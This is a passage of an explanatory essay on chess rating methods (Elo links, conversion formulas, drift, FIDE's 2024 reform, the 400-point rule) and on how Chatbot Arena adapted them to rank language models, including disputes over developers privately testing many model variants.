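Anderssen is an example of such a link. He lost a match to the American Paul Morphy in 1858, with two wins, seven losses and two draws. In 1866 he lost to Wilhelm Steinitz, who later became world champion, with six wins and eight losses. Morphy and Steinitz never played a serious game against each other. By the Elo formula, the first result puts Morphy about 170 points above Anderssen, and the second puts Steinitz about 50 above him. Morphy in 1858 would therefore be about 120 points stronger than Steinitz in 1866.

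The standard error is about 150 points even if Anderssen's strength never changed. But he was 40 in the first match and 48 in the second. If he had become 100 points weaker, Morphy's lead would be 220. As with Agassi, more games wouldn't remove this error. Using several such players helps if their strengths changed in different ways. Paulsen and Kolisch were both more than ten years younger than Anderssen and more likely to be improving at the time.

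### A formula for converting ratings

When two federations share thousands of members, they can replace single links with a conversion formula. The US federation uses one to give a starting rating to players who come with a FIDE rating, and to rate its own members' games in foreign tournaments. In September 2013 its ratings committee took all players with both kinds of rating and fitted a line for FIDE ratings up to 2000:

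US rating = 180 + 0.94 × FIDE rating

This turned a FIDE rating of 1500 into a US rating of 1590. In March 2024 FIDE's reform raised that player to 1700, so the formula had to change. The new FIDE rating equals 800 + 0.6 × the old one, so the old one is (new − 800)/0.6. Putting this into the 2013 line gives the formula that Glickman's 2025 report contains:

US rating = −1073 + 1.5667 × FIDE rating

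The player rated 1700 again comes out at 1590. The first version of the formula, given in *Ratings Committee Report* (Glickman, 2024) as 932 + 0.564 × FIDE, was wrong. It applies FIDE's increase a second time instead of undoing it.

| FIDE rating after the reform | Before the reform | Correct US rating | Faulty US rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 1000 | 1120 | 1722 |
| 1700 | 1500 | 1590 | 1891 |
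| 1800 | 1667 | 1747 | 1947 |
| 2000 | 2000 | 2060 | 2060 |

Players had already said that the converted ratings seemed too high. US Chess published the correction on 30 July 2024 and applied it retroactively, which typically lowered the converted ratings by about 200 points. Such an error also affects players who have no FIDE rating, because an overrated newcomer loses points to their opponents.

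The coefficients of the corrected formula follow exactly from the 2013 line, so the formula still depends on the players who had both ratings that year. The committee had replaced the 2008 conversion because it was out of date after five years.

### Who has two ratings?

A conversion formula is less accurate when the people it is applied to differ from the people used to fit it. In 2013 the committee fitted a separate line for players under 20, 560 + 0.76 × FIDE. At a FIDE rating of 1500 this gives 1700, which is 110 points more than the general formula gives. Young players were stronger in American chess than their FIDE ratings implied, so a different mix of ages among the shared members would have produced a different general formula. The federation uses the youth version for opponents in foreign youth events.

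Nationality could matter as much as age. The formula is fitted to people with both ratings, who have played in American tournaments and probably mostly live in the United States, but the federation also applies it to newcomers from countries such as India and Germany. If a rating of 1500 represents different strengths in those two countries, as Milvang feared, one formula can't be right for both. Fitting it to more Americans would make it more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

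A rating conversion can be correct on average and still have large errors for individual players. A US Chess rulebook update (2025) explains that half of all FIDE players were stronger than the rating given by an old average conversion, FIDE + 50. This is a problem for tournaments with prizes for lower-rated players, so organisers also had a stricter formula, 0.895 × FIDE + 367, which gave a rating that only 10% of players exceeded. At a FIDE rating of 2000, the two formulas differ by 107 points. If the errors follow a normal curve, this gap implies a standard deviation of about 84 points.

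Members can also bias the link by choosing which foreign games get rated. Under the rules in Glickman and Doan's specification, US players with a FIDE rating below 2200 had to opt in before a foreign tournament for the US federation to count their games, which kept them from reporting only good results. In 2025 the federation's ratings committee considered a player who had let his membership lapse for about two years and then wanted his foreign games from that period rated. It advised against letting him pay the missed dues to have them counted, because players could then choose which games to include. The federation's board has since approved automatic updates for all eligible members, according to Glickman's *Ratings Committee Report* (2026).

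The selection problem is greatest when hardly anyone belongs to both groups. World Chess' *The proposed method for converting online ratings into FIDE over-the-board ratings*, a draft for a planned experiment with FIDE, proposes giving online players a first official rating in rapid and blitz chess. The conversion formula is fitted to thousands of people who have both kinds of rating, but it is meant for people without a FIDE rating, who make up more than 99% of the world's players. The draft deliberately sets converted ratings lower than online results suggest, which limits the damage from overrated newcomers. But if the conversion is too low, underrated newcomers will take points from established players.

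## Why do rating scales drift, and what did chess federations do?

A rating scale drifts when the strength that a given rating stands for changes over time. The scale has inflated if today's 1500 players are weaker than those of twenty years ago, and deflated if they are stronger. Underrated newcomers, whether from an online site, another country or the local school, take points from established players. Over the years this can deflate the scale by lowering the ratings of people whose play has not changed.

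### Elo's points argument

Arpad Elo thought the real challenge of running a rating system was keeping its scale steady, and in 1978 he explained why ratings tend to fall. Games between players with the same K-factor only move points from one player to the other, so the pool's total changes only when people join or leave.

Suppose a player enters at 1000, peaks at 2000 and retires at 1800. She takes 1000 points from her opponents on the way up and gives back 200 on the way down, which leaves them with 800 fewer points. If ten such players pass through a pool of 100 others, the others' ratings fall by 80 points on average, even though their strength hasn't changed.

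Most people who stay in competitive chess retire stronger than they began, so ratings normally deflate, and they deflate more when many newcomers are young. Elo thought that beginners who soon quit make little difference. The Virginia prison was an exception, because its beginners started with ratings that were far too high and left points behind.

At several US Opens, large tournaments with players of every level, Elo saw rating points move from higher-rated adults to lower-rated juniors. Before any special corrections, juniors rated under 1700 gained an average of 31 points per tournament, and adults rated over 1700 lost an average of 11.

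### The cost of an underrated opponent

Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, gives the example of an adult rated 1900 who plays a junior rated 1500. The junior has improved and now also plays at 1900 strength. With K = 20, the adult's rating changes as follows:

| Adult's result | Junior listed at 1500 | Junior listed at 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +1.6 | +10 |
| Draw | −8.4 | 0 |
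| Loss | −18.4 | −10 |

The adult is 8.4 points worse off in every row because the wrong rating raises the adult's expected score from 0.50 to 0.92. The 8.4 points are K times that difference, which doesn't depend on the result of the game.

In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, describes how Velpula Sarayu, a young Indian player rated 1845, beat much higher-rated opponents at a tournament in Pontevedra, Spain, in July 2023. Using a formula for juniors who had kept improving while the pandemic stopped official games, Regan estimated her strength at 2398, or at 2224 with an adjustment for sex. By the higher estimate, each of her master-level opponents could expect to lose about 5 rating points by playing her.

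Elo's rule is supposed to correct such errors as more games come in. But FIDE had updated Sarayu's rating ten times between December 2021 and June 2023, all for events in India, and it had gone down slightly. Regan points out that a player who only breaks even against opponents who are 400 points underrated will stay 400 points underrated too.

### Putting points back

Elo's remedy was to add points to the pool, preferably by giving them to the players who had earned them. He listed several ways to do this, and federations have used most of them.

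One remedy is to rate the newcomers in a tournament first and use those new ratings when rating everyone else. If a newcomer's rating exactly fits their results, the rating points that opponents gain and lose against that newcomer cancel out. This protects the opponents' ratings as a group, but it also means that games against newcomers can no longer show whether the whole group is overrated.

Another is to give young players a higher K-factor. FIDE uses 40 for players under 18 who are rated below 2300. In a game between a junior and an adult, the number of points created is

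(K of the junior − K of the adult) × (S − E)

where S and E are the junior's actual and expected scores. If Ghita's junior has K = 40 and draws, the junior gains 16.8 points and the adult loses 8.4, so 8.4 points are new. If juniors do worse than expected, points disappear instead. The rule therefore adds points only when juniors really are underrated, which is what Elo wanted. But the adult still loses 8.4 points, and the juniors' ratings swing more from one result to the next.

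A higher K also adds no points overall when two juniors with the same K play each other, even if both have improved. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a study for FIDE, Sonas (2023) quotes the Scottish player Douglas Bryson on a remedy that Scotland introduced in 1976. The Scottish system adds points to a junior's rating, depending on age, before calculating the opponent's expected score. If the addition is 100 points, two juniors rated 1000 each have an expected score of 0.36 against the other, so both gain 0.14 × K from a draw. The drawback is that juniors who have stopped improving also gain points.

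Bonus points reward unusually good results at any age. In the current American rules, which Glickman and Doan set out, a player who gains K(S − E) points in an event receives a further

bonus = K(S − E) − 10√m

whenever this is positive. Here m is the number of games, and three-game events count as four. Someone with K = 33⅓ who scores 3½ out of 4, when the ratings predicted 1½, gains 66.7 points in the ordinary way. The threshold is 10√4, or 20, so the bonus is 46.7 and the total gain 113. To prevent abuse, the federation gives no bonus to a player who meets the same opponent more than twice.

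Bonuses are a problem because players can also earn them by luck. Suppose a correctly rated player with this K-factor plays four games against equals, with no draws. The player has a 1-in-4 chance of scoring three points, which earns a bonus of 13.3 rating points, and a 1-in-16 chance of scoring four, which earns 46.7. The average bonus is 6.3 rating points per tournament, and no penalty for bad results offsets it. The multiplier in the formula therefore controls how fast new rating points enter the pool. The federation lowered it to 10 in January 2025, which made bonuses larger and more frequent.

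Feedback points compensate the opponents of underrated players. If a junior scores 60% instead of an expected 30%, Elo's version gives each opponent 0.3 × K points back. The American practice of rating each event twice has a similar effect. Both methods treat a good tournament as proof of strength, so the compensation inflates ratings if the junior was merely lucky.

Rating floors also create points, though they have other purposes. An American player's floor is 200 points below their highest established rating, rounded down to the next hundred, so someone who peaked at 1941 can't fall below 1700. These floors run from 1200 to 2100. Players who have kept a rating above 2200 for 300 games get a floor of 2200. A player who wins $4,000 or more in a section for players rated under 1800 gets a floor of 1800, which keeps them out of that section in future.

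Suppose the player who peaked at 1941 declines to a strength of 1500. A correctly rated 1500 player will score 50% against him, although the formula expects 24%. With K = 20, that opponent will gain about 5 points per game on average. The declining player's rating stays near the floor, so these points are new to the rating pool. They counteract deflation, but they go only to people who play someone on a floor, and the rating list overstates the declining player's strength by 200 points.

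### How can anyone measure drift?

A federation that adds points has to know how many are missing. Game results can't provide that number, because they don't determine the overall level of the scale. Measuring drift requires a reference outside the results that stays the same over time.

Elo suggested watching the average rating of established players between about 25 and 40, whose strength should change little. Glickman's *US Chess Ratings* page reports that he and Ken Sloan did this for American players aged 35 to 45. These players' ratings generally fell during the 1990s, which Glickman took as possible evidence of deflation.

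The conclusion depends on whether players of that age maintain their playing strength. Elo put the peak at about 36. Sonas compared actual and expected scores at each age in FIDE-rated games from 2015 to 2021 and found that players beat their expected scores until about 29 and fell short afterwards. Players aged 35 to 37 scored 53.7%, where their ratings predicted 55.5%. If American players in the 1990s followed the same pattern, ageing caused some of the decline that Glickman and Sloan found.

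Sonas chose 20 to 38 as the stable range because players of those ages scored within two percentage points of expectation. This choice is slightly circular, because players in a deflating pool have to keep improving just to keep the same rating, which makes ratings peak at an earlier age than strength does. The problem is probably small, since studies of players' moves also put the peak at around 30 (Howard, 2026, *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*).

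Those studies use a second measure of skill, the quality of a player's moves. Chess programs are now far stronger than any human, so they can evaluate moves without using the game's result. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) took games from three periods, choosing those in which both players were rated close to the same round number, such as 2400. The program Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each position. The study excluded the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

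They then fitted a model of an imperfect player. If a move is worse than the best one by δ pawns, after an adjustment for how far ahead either side is, the model gives it a weight

y = exp(−(δ/s)ᶜ)

and a probability of p^(1/y), where p is the probability of the best move. The parameter s measures how well the player tells good moves from slightly worse ones, and a smaller s means a stronger player. With s = 0.09, a move that is 0.09 pawns worse than the best has a weight of 0.37. A player who finds the best move half the time would choose this one about 15% of the time. The exponent c describes how consistently a player avoids bad moves. Regan and Haworth fixed it for each rating, so that s alone shows any change between periods.

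| Rating | s in 1976–79 | s in 1991–94 | s in 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| 2400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 2500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |

The paper concluded that there had been little or no inflation, and if anything some deflation. In 2006–09 the value of s for 2200 players was 0.120, so the 2300 players of the late 1970s played about as well as players rated 2245 thirty years later, which would be deflation of about 55 points. But the 2500 players of the 1970s played like later players rated about 2550, which would be inflation of about 50 points. The paper gave no margins of error for s, so differences this small may be noise.

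This result surprised many chess fans, who had long suspected inflation at the top. Only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700 in the 1970s, while Howard counts 35 such players in July 2026. If a 2700 rating still reflects the same quality of play, more players have now reached that level.

The quality of players' moves suggests that ratings deflated in later years. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* measured the average value that players lost per move. It found no significant change at a given rating between 1993 and 2004. After that, errors became smaller at every rating level, so a player in 2019 was stronger than one with the same rating in 2000.

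Underrated juniors may not account for all of that change. If computers helped everyone improve equally, players' results and ratings would stay the same, but each rating would represent stronger play. Elo wanted a rating to mean the same proficiency from one decade to the next, so by his standard this is also deflation, even though no one has lost points to underrated opponents.

### How FIDE's scale stretched

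FIDE's first lists contained fewer than 600 players, with men rated above 2200 and women above a lower minimum. FIDE later admitted weaker players by lowering the minimum to 2005 in 1993, 1800 in 2001, 1600 in 2004 and 1400 in 2006, and then in two further steps to 1000 at the end of 2012. By December 2025 the list had 528,064 names.

In 2023 FIDE asked the statistician Jeff Sonas, a long-standing adviser, to check its rating system. His final report, *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas 2024), compared expected and actual scores over five years of games. Players rated 200 points above their opponents were expected to score 76% but scored 68%. With K = 20, a favourite loses about 16 points over ten such games. Players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8% against players rated near 1400 but scored 19%.

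Some shortfall is normal because a rating is only an estimate. Glicko's formula lowers the favourite's expected score from 76% to 74% when each player's rating has an uncertainty of 100 points. Much larger errors would be needed to lower it to 68%. The shortfall had also been growing since at least 2008.

Sonas's explanation was that the ratings had spread too far apart. Against 1400-rated opponents, players rated from 1000 to 2200 performed as if their ratings ran only from 1144 to 1865. Between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were about 60% of the published differences. Players in the middle of the list did better than expected against stronger opponents and worse than expected against weaker ones, so neither "overrated" nor "underrated" described them as a group.

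The Polish grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja objected that the figures might show only that juniors improve and older players decline. To answer him, Sonas worked out the stable age range and repeated part of the analysis. He estimated that the pool was missing a total of about 110 million points.

Regan had independent evidence for a stretched scale. In his data, the share of moves that matched a chess program's first choice rose linearly with rating above about 2000. Below 2000 the line bent, because weak players found better moves than their ratings implied. One of his measures suggested that players rated 1000 belonged at about 1335, but he left open whether the right correction at the bottom was closer to 200 or 400 points.

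### A formula that took points from the pool

Sonas blamed the formula that set players' first ratings. It relied almost entirely on a newcomer's first few results, so lucky newcomers were rated too high and unlucky ones too low. From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points. The two effects roughly cancelled because 46% of newcomers started between 1600 and 1899 and the rest were spread above and below that range.

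After 2015 this balance disappeared, because the most common first ratings were now between 1000 and 1199, where newcomers gained the most points from other players. These newcomers were underrated even before they improved. More of them joined each month, and their opponents, now slightly underrated themselves, passed part of the loss on to the players they faced next.

Sonas also noted that the number of players rated 2200 or higher had stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 since 2010, while the full rating list grew rapidly. He found it hard to believe that so few of the new players had become masters. His evidence is suggestive, but many of the new players were children or casual amateurs who may never reach that level.

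About a dozen years earlier, Sonas had proposed adding two hypothetical draws against 1600-rated opponents to every newcomer's results. FIDE's rating officials rejected the idea, partly because 1600 seemed arbitrary. Sonas later thought his proposal would have prevented much of the damage.

### The 2024 reform

FIDE (2023) invited public comments on Sonas's proposals and received more than 150. The reform took effect on 1 March 2024. Everyone rated below 2000 received a single increase of

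0.40 × (2000 − rating)

so a 1000 player rose to 1400 and a 1950 player to 1970. This squeezed a range of 1,000 points into 600, matching the 60% that Sonas had measured. About 350,000 players, or 85% of the list, gained some 70 million points between them.

FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and capped first ratings at 2200. It now adds two hypothetical draws against opponents rated 1800 to each newcomer's results, which pulls first ratings towards 1800 as a prior would. For example, a newcomer who scores one point in five games against opponents rated 1500 has a performance rating of about 1260 from those games alone. With the two draws, the score becomes two out of seven against an average of 1586, which gives about 1430. Sonas chose 1800 because it worked best in simulations. It is a little above the level he expected of newcomers, and he wanted the extra points to counter deflation.

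He tested all the changes together by applying them to the January 2022 ratings and recalculating the next two years with the real results. They closed about two thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores. A milder version, which raised players rated 1000 only to 1200, closed a third. The rest of the gap came mainly from players rated above 2000, whose ratings FIDE did not adjust.

Otto Milvang, the Norwegian arbiter who had worried about national differences, argued that the reform would undo past deflation but not prevent more. In Svensen's account, Milvang said that talented juniors would still take points from established players as they climbed. He also thought that a minimum of 1400 would make ratings up to about 1600 unreliable, and proposed removing the minimum so that weak players could have ratings too. In Sonas's earlier simulations, however, deflation quickly returned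 when the range below 1400 stayed open.

They mostly agreed on the main point. Sonas warned that juniors with K = 40 mostly play one another and so create no points as they improve. He thought FIDE might eventually need something like the Scottish additions, but he wanted to keep the system simple enough for players to calculate their own ratings.

### What happened next

Ghita, writing as vladchess, made an early check in *FIDE rating changes* using Sonas's age groups. Between March and October 2024, the average rating rose by 2 points among players under 20, fell by 3 among those aged 20 to 38, and fell by 7 among older players. He called this mild deflation compared with previous years.

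The new formula for first ratings seemed to raise them less than its designer had hoped. Players who joined during 2023 had an average rating of 1331, which FIDE's increase would have turned into 1599. Those who joined after the reform averaged only 1571. But the two groups may not be comparable, because the hypothetical draws lift some newcomers above 1400 who would previously have been too weak to get a rating. The average can therefore be lower even if the formula gives each player a higher rating.

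Ghita's later article *FIDE Ratings Revisited* reports that the average rating fell by about a point a month up to June 2025, and that the ratings marking fixed percentiles, including the top 1%, also fell. New players can lower both measures without any deflation, which makes the declines weaker evidence of it. About 3,500 people joined each month. If the existing players averaged 1700, for example, newcomers at 1571 would by themselves lower the average of half a million players by 0.9 points a month. Adding low-rated players also lowers the percentile ratings, because the top 1% of a larger list includes more people.

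In Ghita's data up to December 2025, players under 18 still gain points, though more slowly than before the reform, and players over 50 lose the most. Ghita, who sells a book about how to repair the ratings, concludes that the reform partly corrected newcomers' starting ratings but left the mechanism in place. That fits Elo's argument, but older players would lose points even in a perfectly stable system. A better test would be to repeat Sonas's comparison of expected and actual scores on games played since the reform, which nobody seems to have done.

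Howard's figures up to 2026 appear to show less drift. The average rating of all players above 2205 has stayed roughly constant since the early 1980s, but it would hardly change even if there were deflation. If everyone's rating fell by 50 points, the players just above 2205 would drop out of the calculation, and the average of those who remained would be about the same as before. The number of players above 2205 would be more informative.

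### The 400-point rule

Elo's formula is least accurate for very unequal opponents, so FIDE has long limited the gap it uses. Under the 400-point rule, a larger difference counts as 400 points, which gives the favourite an expected score of 92%. A top grandmaster with K = 10 gains at least 0.8 points for every win, even against a beginner. The favourite loses 4.2 points for a draw, so any score above 92% gains rating overall.

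The rule is fair if favourites score about 92%, as it assumes, but their actual scores changed as the scale stretched. Sonas looked at games in which the favourite was rated 2400 to 2799 and led by at least 412 points. These favourites scored more than 95% in 2010 and 2011, so the rule gave them extra rating points. They scored 94.2% in 2016 and 2017, and 92.1% in 2022 and 2023. Favourites rated below 2400 had never averaged more than 92%.

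In January 2022, FIDE limited the 400-point rule, which counts larger rating gaps as 400 points, to one game per player per tournament, although the data no longer supported tightening it. In every other such game, a favourite with K = 20 and a 600-point lead had an expected score of 98% and ended up 1.2 points lower than under the old rule. Smerdon (2023) estimated that about 24,000 players had lost points because of the change, and proposed returning those points. The March 2024 reform restored the old rule.

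The rule lasted 19 months. In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, needed more games to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. He entered two small American events and beat 11 opponents, some rated as low as 1800. Each win earned him 0.8 rating points, for a total of about nine. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said at least five other top players had also been exploiting the rule.

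Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has used the full rating gap for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 people. A win now brings them 0.1 points when the gap exceeds about 620, and nothing when it exceeds 735. A draw at that gap loses them 5 points. The change stops players from collecting points in weak tournaments, but it replaces an expected score that was too low for Nakamura with one that nobody can exceed. In *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, Svensen reports Macieja's objection that the formula is known to underestimate weak players at large gaps, so top players should now expect to lose points against them. Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations.

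As worded, the new rule also removes points from the pool. The weaker player's expected score is still 8%, so someone with K = 20 who loses to Nakamura gives up 1.6 points, and Nakamura gains none. Such games are too rare for this to matter much.

FIDE had gone further in rapid and blitz chess in December 2024, when it stopped rating games between players 600 or more points apart if either was rated above 2600. But its software kept counting those games until September 2025, when FIDE removed the points that grandmasters such as Oleksandr Bortnyk had gained from them. The English grandmaster David Howell favored a narrower remedy in Nakamura's case. He thought FIDE could have left the rating formula alone and required a minimum average opponent rating for anyone trying to qualify for the Candidates.

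## What happened when these methods were used to rank language models?

A language model with fixed weights should be easier to rate than a chess player, because it doesn't improve, age or choose its opponents, and it can be compared with other models thousands of times a month. The largest test is Chatbot Arena, a public website that the university research group LMSYS opened in 2023. The site later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

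A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each vote counts as the result of one game between the two models.

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first list in *Chatbot Arena* in May 2023, ranking nine models on 4,700 votes. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) give later figures of 130 models and 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 per model. They contrast this with reward-model training, where each response usually has one comparison. Arena's text leaderboard had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Arena counts more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards.

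With 26,000 votes against equally rated opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 2 points. Most of the difficulties therefore came from the rating method, the choice of models and the voters.

### The order of the votes

Zheng's team began with Elo's online rule. Every model started at 1000, and a copy of the early code on Hugging Face sets K at 4, well below what chess federations use. Even with this small K, when a model faces equally strong models, its rating keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 19 points, however many votes arrive, because each vote's effect fades over the next few hundred votes. A Bradley–Terry fit to 8,000 votes would have a standard error of about 4 points.

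In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated contests between models with fixed chances of winning, then replayed the same results in different orders and with different K-factors. When two models were close in strength, the order could decide which one ranked higher. The researchers recommended averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders.

Ana and Boris's twelve games showed the same dependence on order. For a model that never changes, it only adds noise.

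The operators first tried to find a K that kept ratings stable but let new models climb quickly. They then averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffled orders of the votes. This steadied the ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they described how much a single online run fluctuated. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The average ratings and the ranking hardly changed, but the intervals now depended properly on the number of votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that the site still fits the Bradley–Terry model and converts the result to Elo's scale.

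### Which models meet

At launch, Zheng's team paired models they expected to be close in strength, then switched to random pairs for better coverage. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) later tested a rule that favours the pairs whose next vote should narrow the confidence intervals most. In simulations based on real ratings, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate every pair's win rate equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings equally well.

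A language model's strength depends on the question, so the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each language model a single strength, is not exactly right. Uneven pairing can therefore bias the ratings as well as affect their precision. Chiang's team compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations.

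When no single rating can fit all of a model's results, its rating depends on how often it is compared with each opponent. Suppose two established models have equal ratings, and a new model wins 60% of its votes against one and 40% against the other. If nine tenths of its votes come from the first pairing, its overall score is 58%, which puts it 56 points above them. If both pairings had equal weight, its rating would be the same as theirs.

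Arena therefore weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs, which increases random error. With 900 votes in one pairing and 100 in the other, weighting the two pairings equally raises the standard error of the new model's score by two thirds. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which records changes since July 2025, reports wider intervals and more ties after Arena improved the weighting.

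The intervals also allow for a model that is only approximately right. The usual variance formula is H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, the matrix behind effective resistance. Chiang and colleagues use the "sandwich" formula

variance = H⁻¹GH⁻¹

Here G is the sum of the squared slopes from the individual votes. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, G is close to H and the formula reduces to the usual one. If not, the formula still measures how much the best-fitting ratings would vary with a new set of votes.

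The interval around an Arena rating is calculated as if votes were independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the Arena data it uses don't identify voters, so one person may have cast many votes. A few busy voters with unusual taste could shift a rating by more than its interval suggests. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the players' moves decide the game.

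Some voting biases resemble the advantage of playing White or playing at home. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into surprise comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena adds a term for each bias to the rating gap in the Bradley–Terry formula and estimates these terms along with the ratings. It does the same for answer length and formatting, to separate style from substance. It is debatable whether this last adjustment is a correction, because some people may want a longer answer.

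### Where the scale starts

The online rule kept the average rating at the starting value. The nine ratings at launch ranged from 858 to 1169 and averaged 999. Because the average is fixed, a model's rating falls whenever stronger models arrive, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimates that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average model from May 2023, a gain of about 220 rating points in fifteen months.

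A Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between ratings, so the overall level has to be chosen. Chiang's team set one model's strength to zero, and the notebook code in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) uses 1000 as its base. LMSYS's code later shifted all the ratings by the same amount so that Mixtral 8x7B, a model whose weights can be downloaded and kept unchanged, was rated 1114. Chess federations have never had such a fixed reference, because no human player stays the same for decades.

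Fixing the level still doesn't make scores from different fits comparable. An example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source rating code, uses votes released in July 2025 and rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1124 and a version of ChatGPT-4o at 1078. In the autumn of 2025, LMArena's public leaderboard rated them at 1462 and 1448. The gap between them was 46 points in the first fit and 14 in the second, so subtracting a constant can't reconcile the two. The fits used different votes, and the public leaderboard probably also adjusted for style.

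Some automated rankings use an anchor in a stronger sense. A language model judge compares every model only with the anchor, so the comparison graph is a star. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) favours anchors of middling strength. This fits the information formula p(1 − p), by which a comparison that one side wins 95% of the time is about a fifth as informative as an even one.

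With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, the ranking put 98% of pairs in the same order as a full set of comparisons by the same judge. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the anchor, it matched on 95%. Each ranking agreed with Arena's human voters on only about 76% of pairs, so replacing people with a model judge affected the order much more than the choice between these two anchors.

### Private tests and unequal samples

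The leaderboard soon became important to developers. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, wrote that people were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. That gave companies a reason to look for advantages in the rules.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes and accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large companies. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. A company could publish its best result and withdraw the other variants.

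Picking the highest-scoring of the 27 variants would inflate the score even if all were equally good. If each variant received 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena now requires, each score would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 would on average be 22 points too high. In November 2026, first place and fifth place were 20 points apart.

The American chess federation has a similar problem with members who want to choose which foreign games count toward their ratings, so it makes them decide before the tournament. Chess has no equivalent, though, of entering 27 variants of a language model and keeping the one with the luckiest score.

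Singh's team also found that Arena sampled models unequally. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In chess this would matter little, because extra games make a rating more precise but not higher. On Arena, developers can also train on the games, because the site shares conversations with them. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a test built from the site's prompts. A language model judges that test, so the gain among human voters could be smaller.

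LMArena replied that every company could submit models for testing, and that if one company chose to submit more, this didn't mean its competitors were treated unfairly. It said it had published its policy on private tests in March 2024. It also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try.

The reply is partly right, because a developer who tests several variants and releases the best one has improved the product. Only the part of the score that came from luck is misleading, and new votes reduce that error. Adding 9,000 new votes to the original 1,000 cuts the expected error from 22 points to about 2.

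Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows private tests of several variants. Since September 2025, however, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% must be between two public models.

### Retired and altered models

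Singh's team counted 243 public models and found that Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 of them, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Retired models can't be compared with new ones, so the comparison graph becomes sparser. The team argued that old votes also become less relevant as people's prompts change. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles.

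All nine models from the first leaderboard were still listed in November 2026, and six of them filled the last six places. The new Gemini 4 models have almost certainly never met these early models, so they are compared through several generations of other models, much as Elo linked nineteenth-century chess masters. Reweighting can't keep the scores unbiased when some pairs never meet, although Arena claims in its policy that it does so however the pairs are chosen. Chiang and colleagues' corresponding result for win rates requires every pair to have some chance of being chosen.

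In an early case, LMSYS had combined the votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. People might have preferred the older version, but LMSYS saw two other possible explanations. Voters or their prompts might have changed, or the comparison might have been unfair because the March version was retired in June and was never compared with the newer models.

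Chess historians have the same doubts about Morphy and Steinitz, who can't play new games, but LMSYS could test its retired model again. It put the March version back online, and after 1,000 new votes the model was still doing well. In November 2026 the March version ranked 307th on the leaderboard, and the June version ranked 318th.

The ratings treated two different models as one player because they shared a name. The single-strength model of tennis made a similar mistake by giving Andre Agassi the same strength at 22 and 35. But a company can replace the model behind a name overnight and without notice, whereas people change gradually. If the date of the change is known, the site can split the record at that point. In March 2026, for instance, Arena gave an older version of an xAI image model its own dated name. It has also listed copies of one image model separately because different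 companies were hosting them.

Llama 4 Maverick had this problem from the start, because Meta entered an experimental version. That version ranks ninth in *Arena-Rank*'s example, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026 the released version was 260th, 99 places below Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adjustments for style may account for part of the difference. Arena now requires any company that shows a model there before its public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

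### First place by two votes

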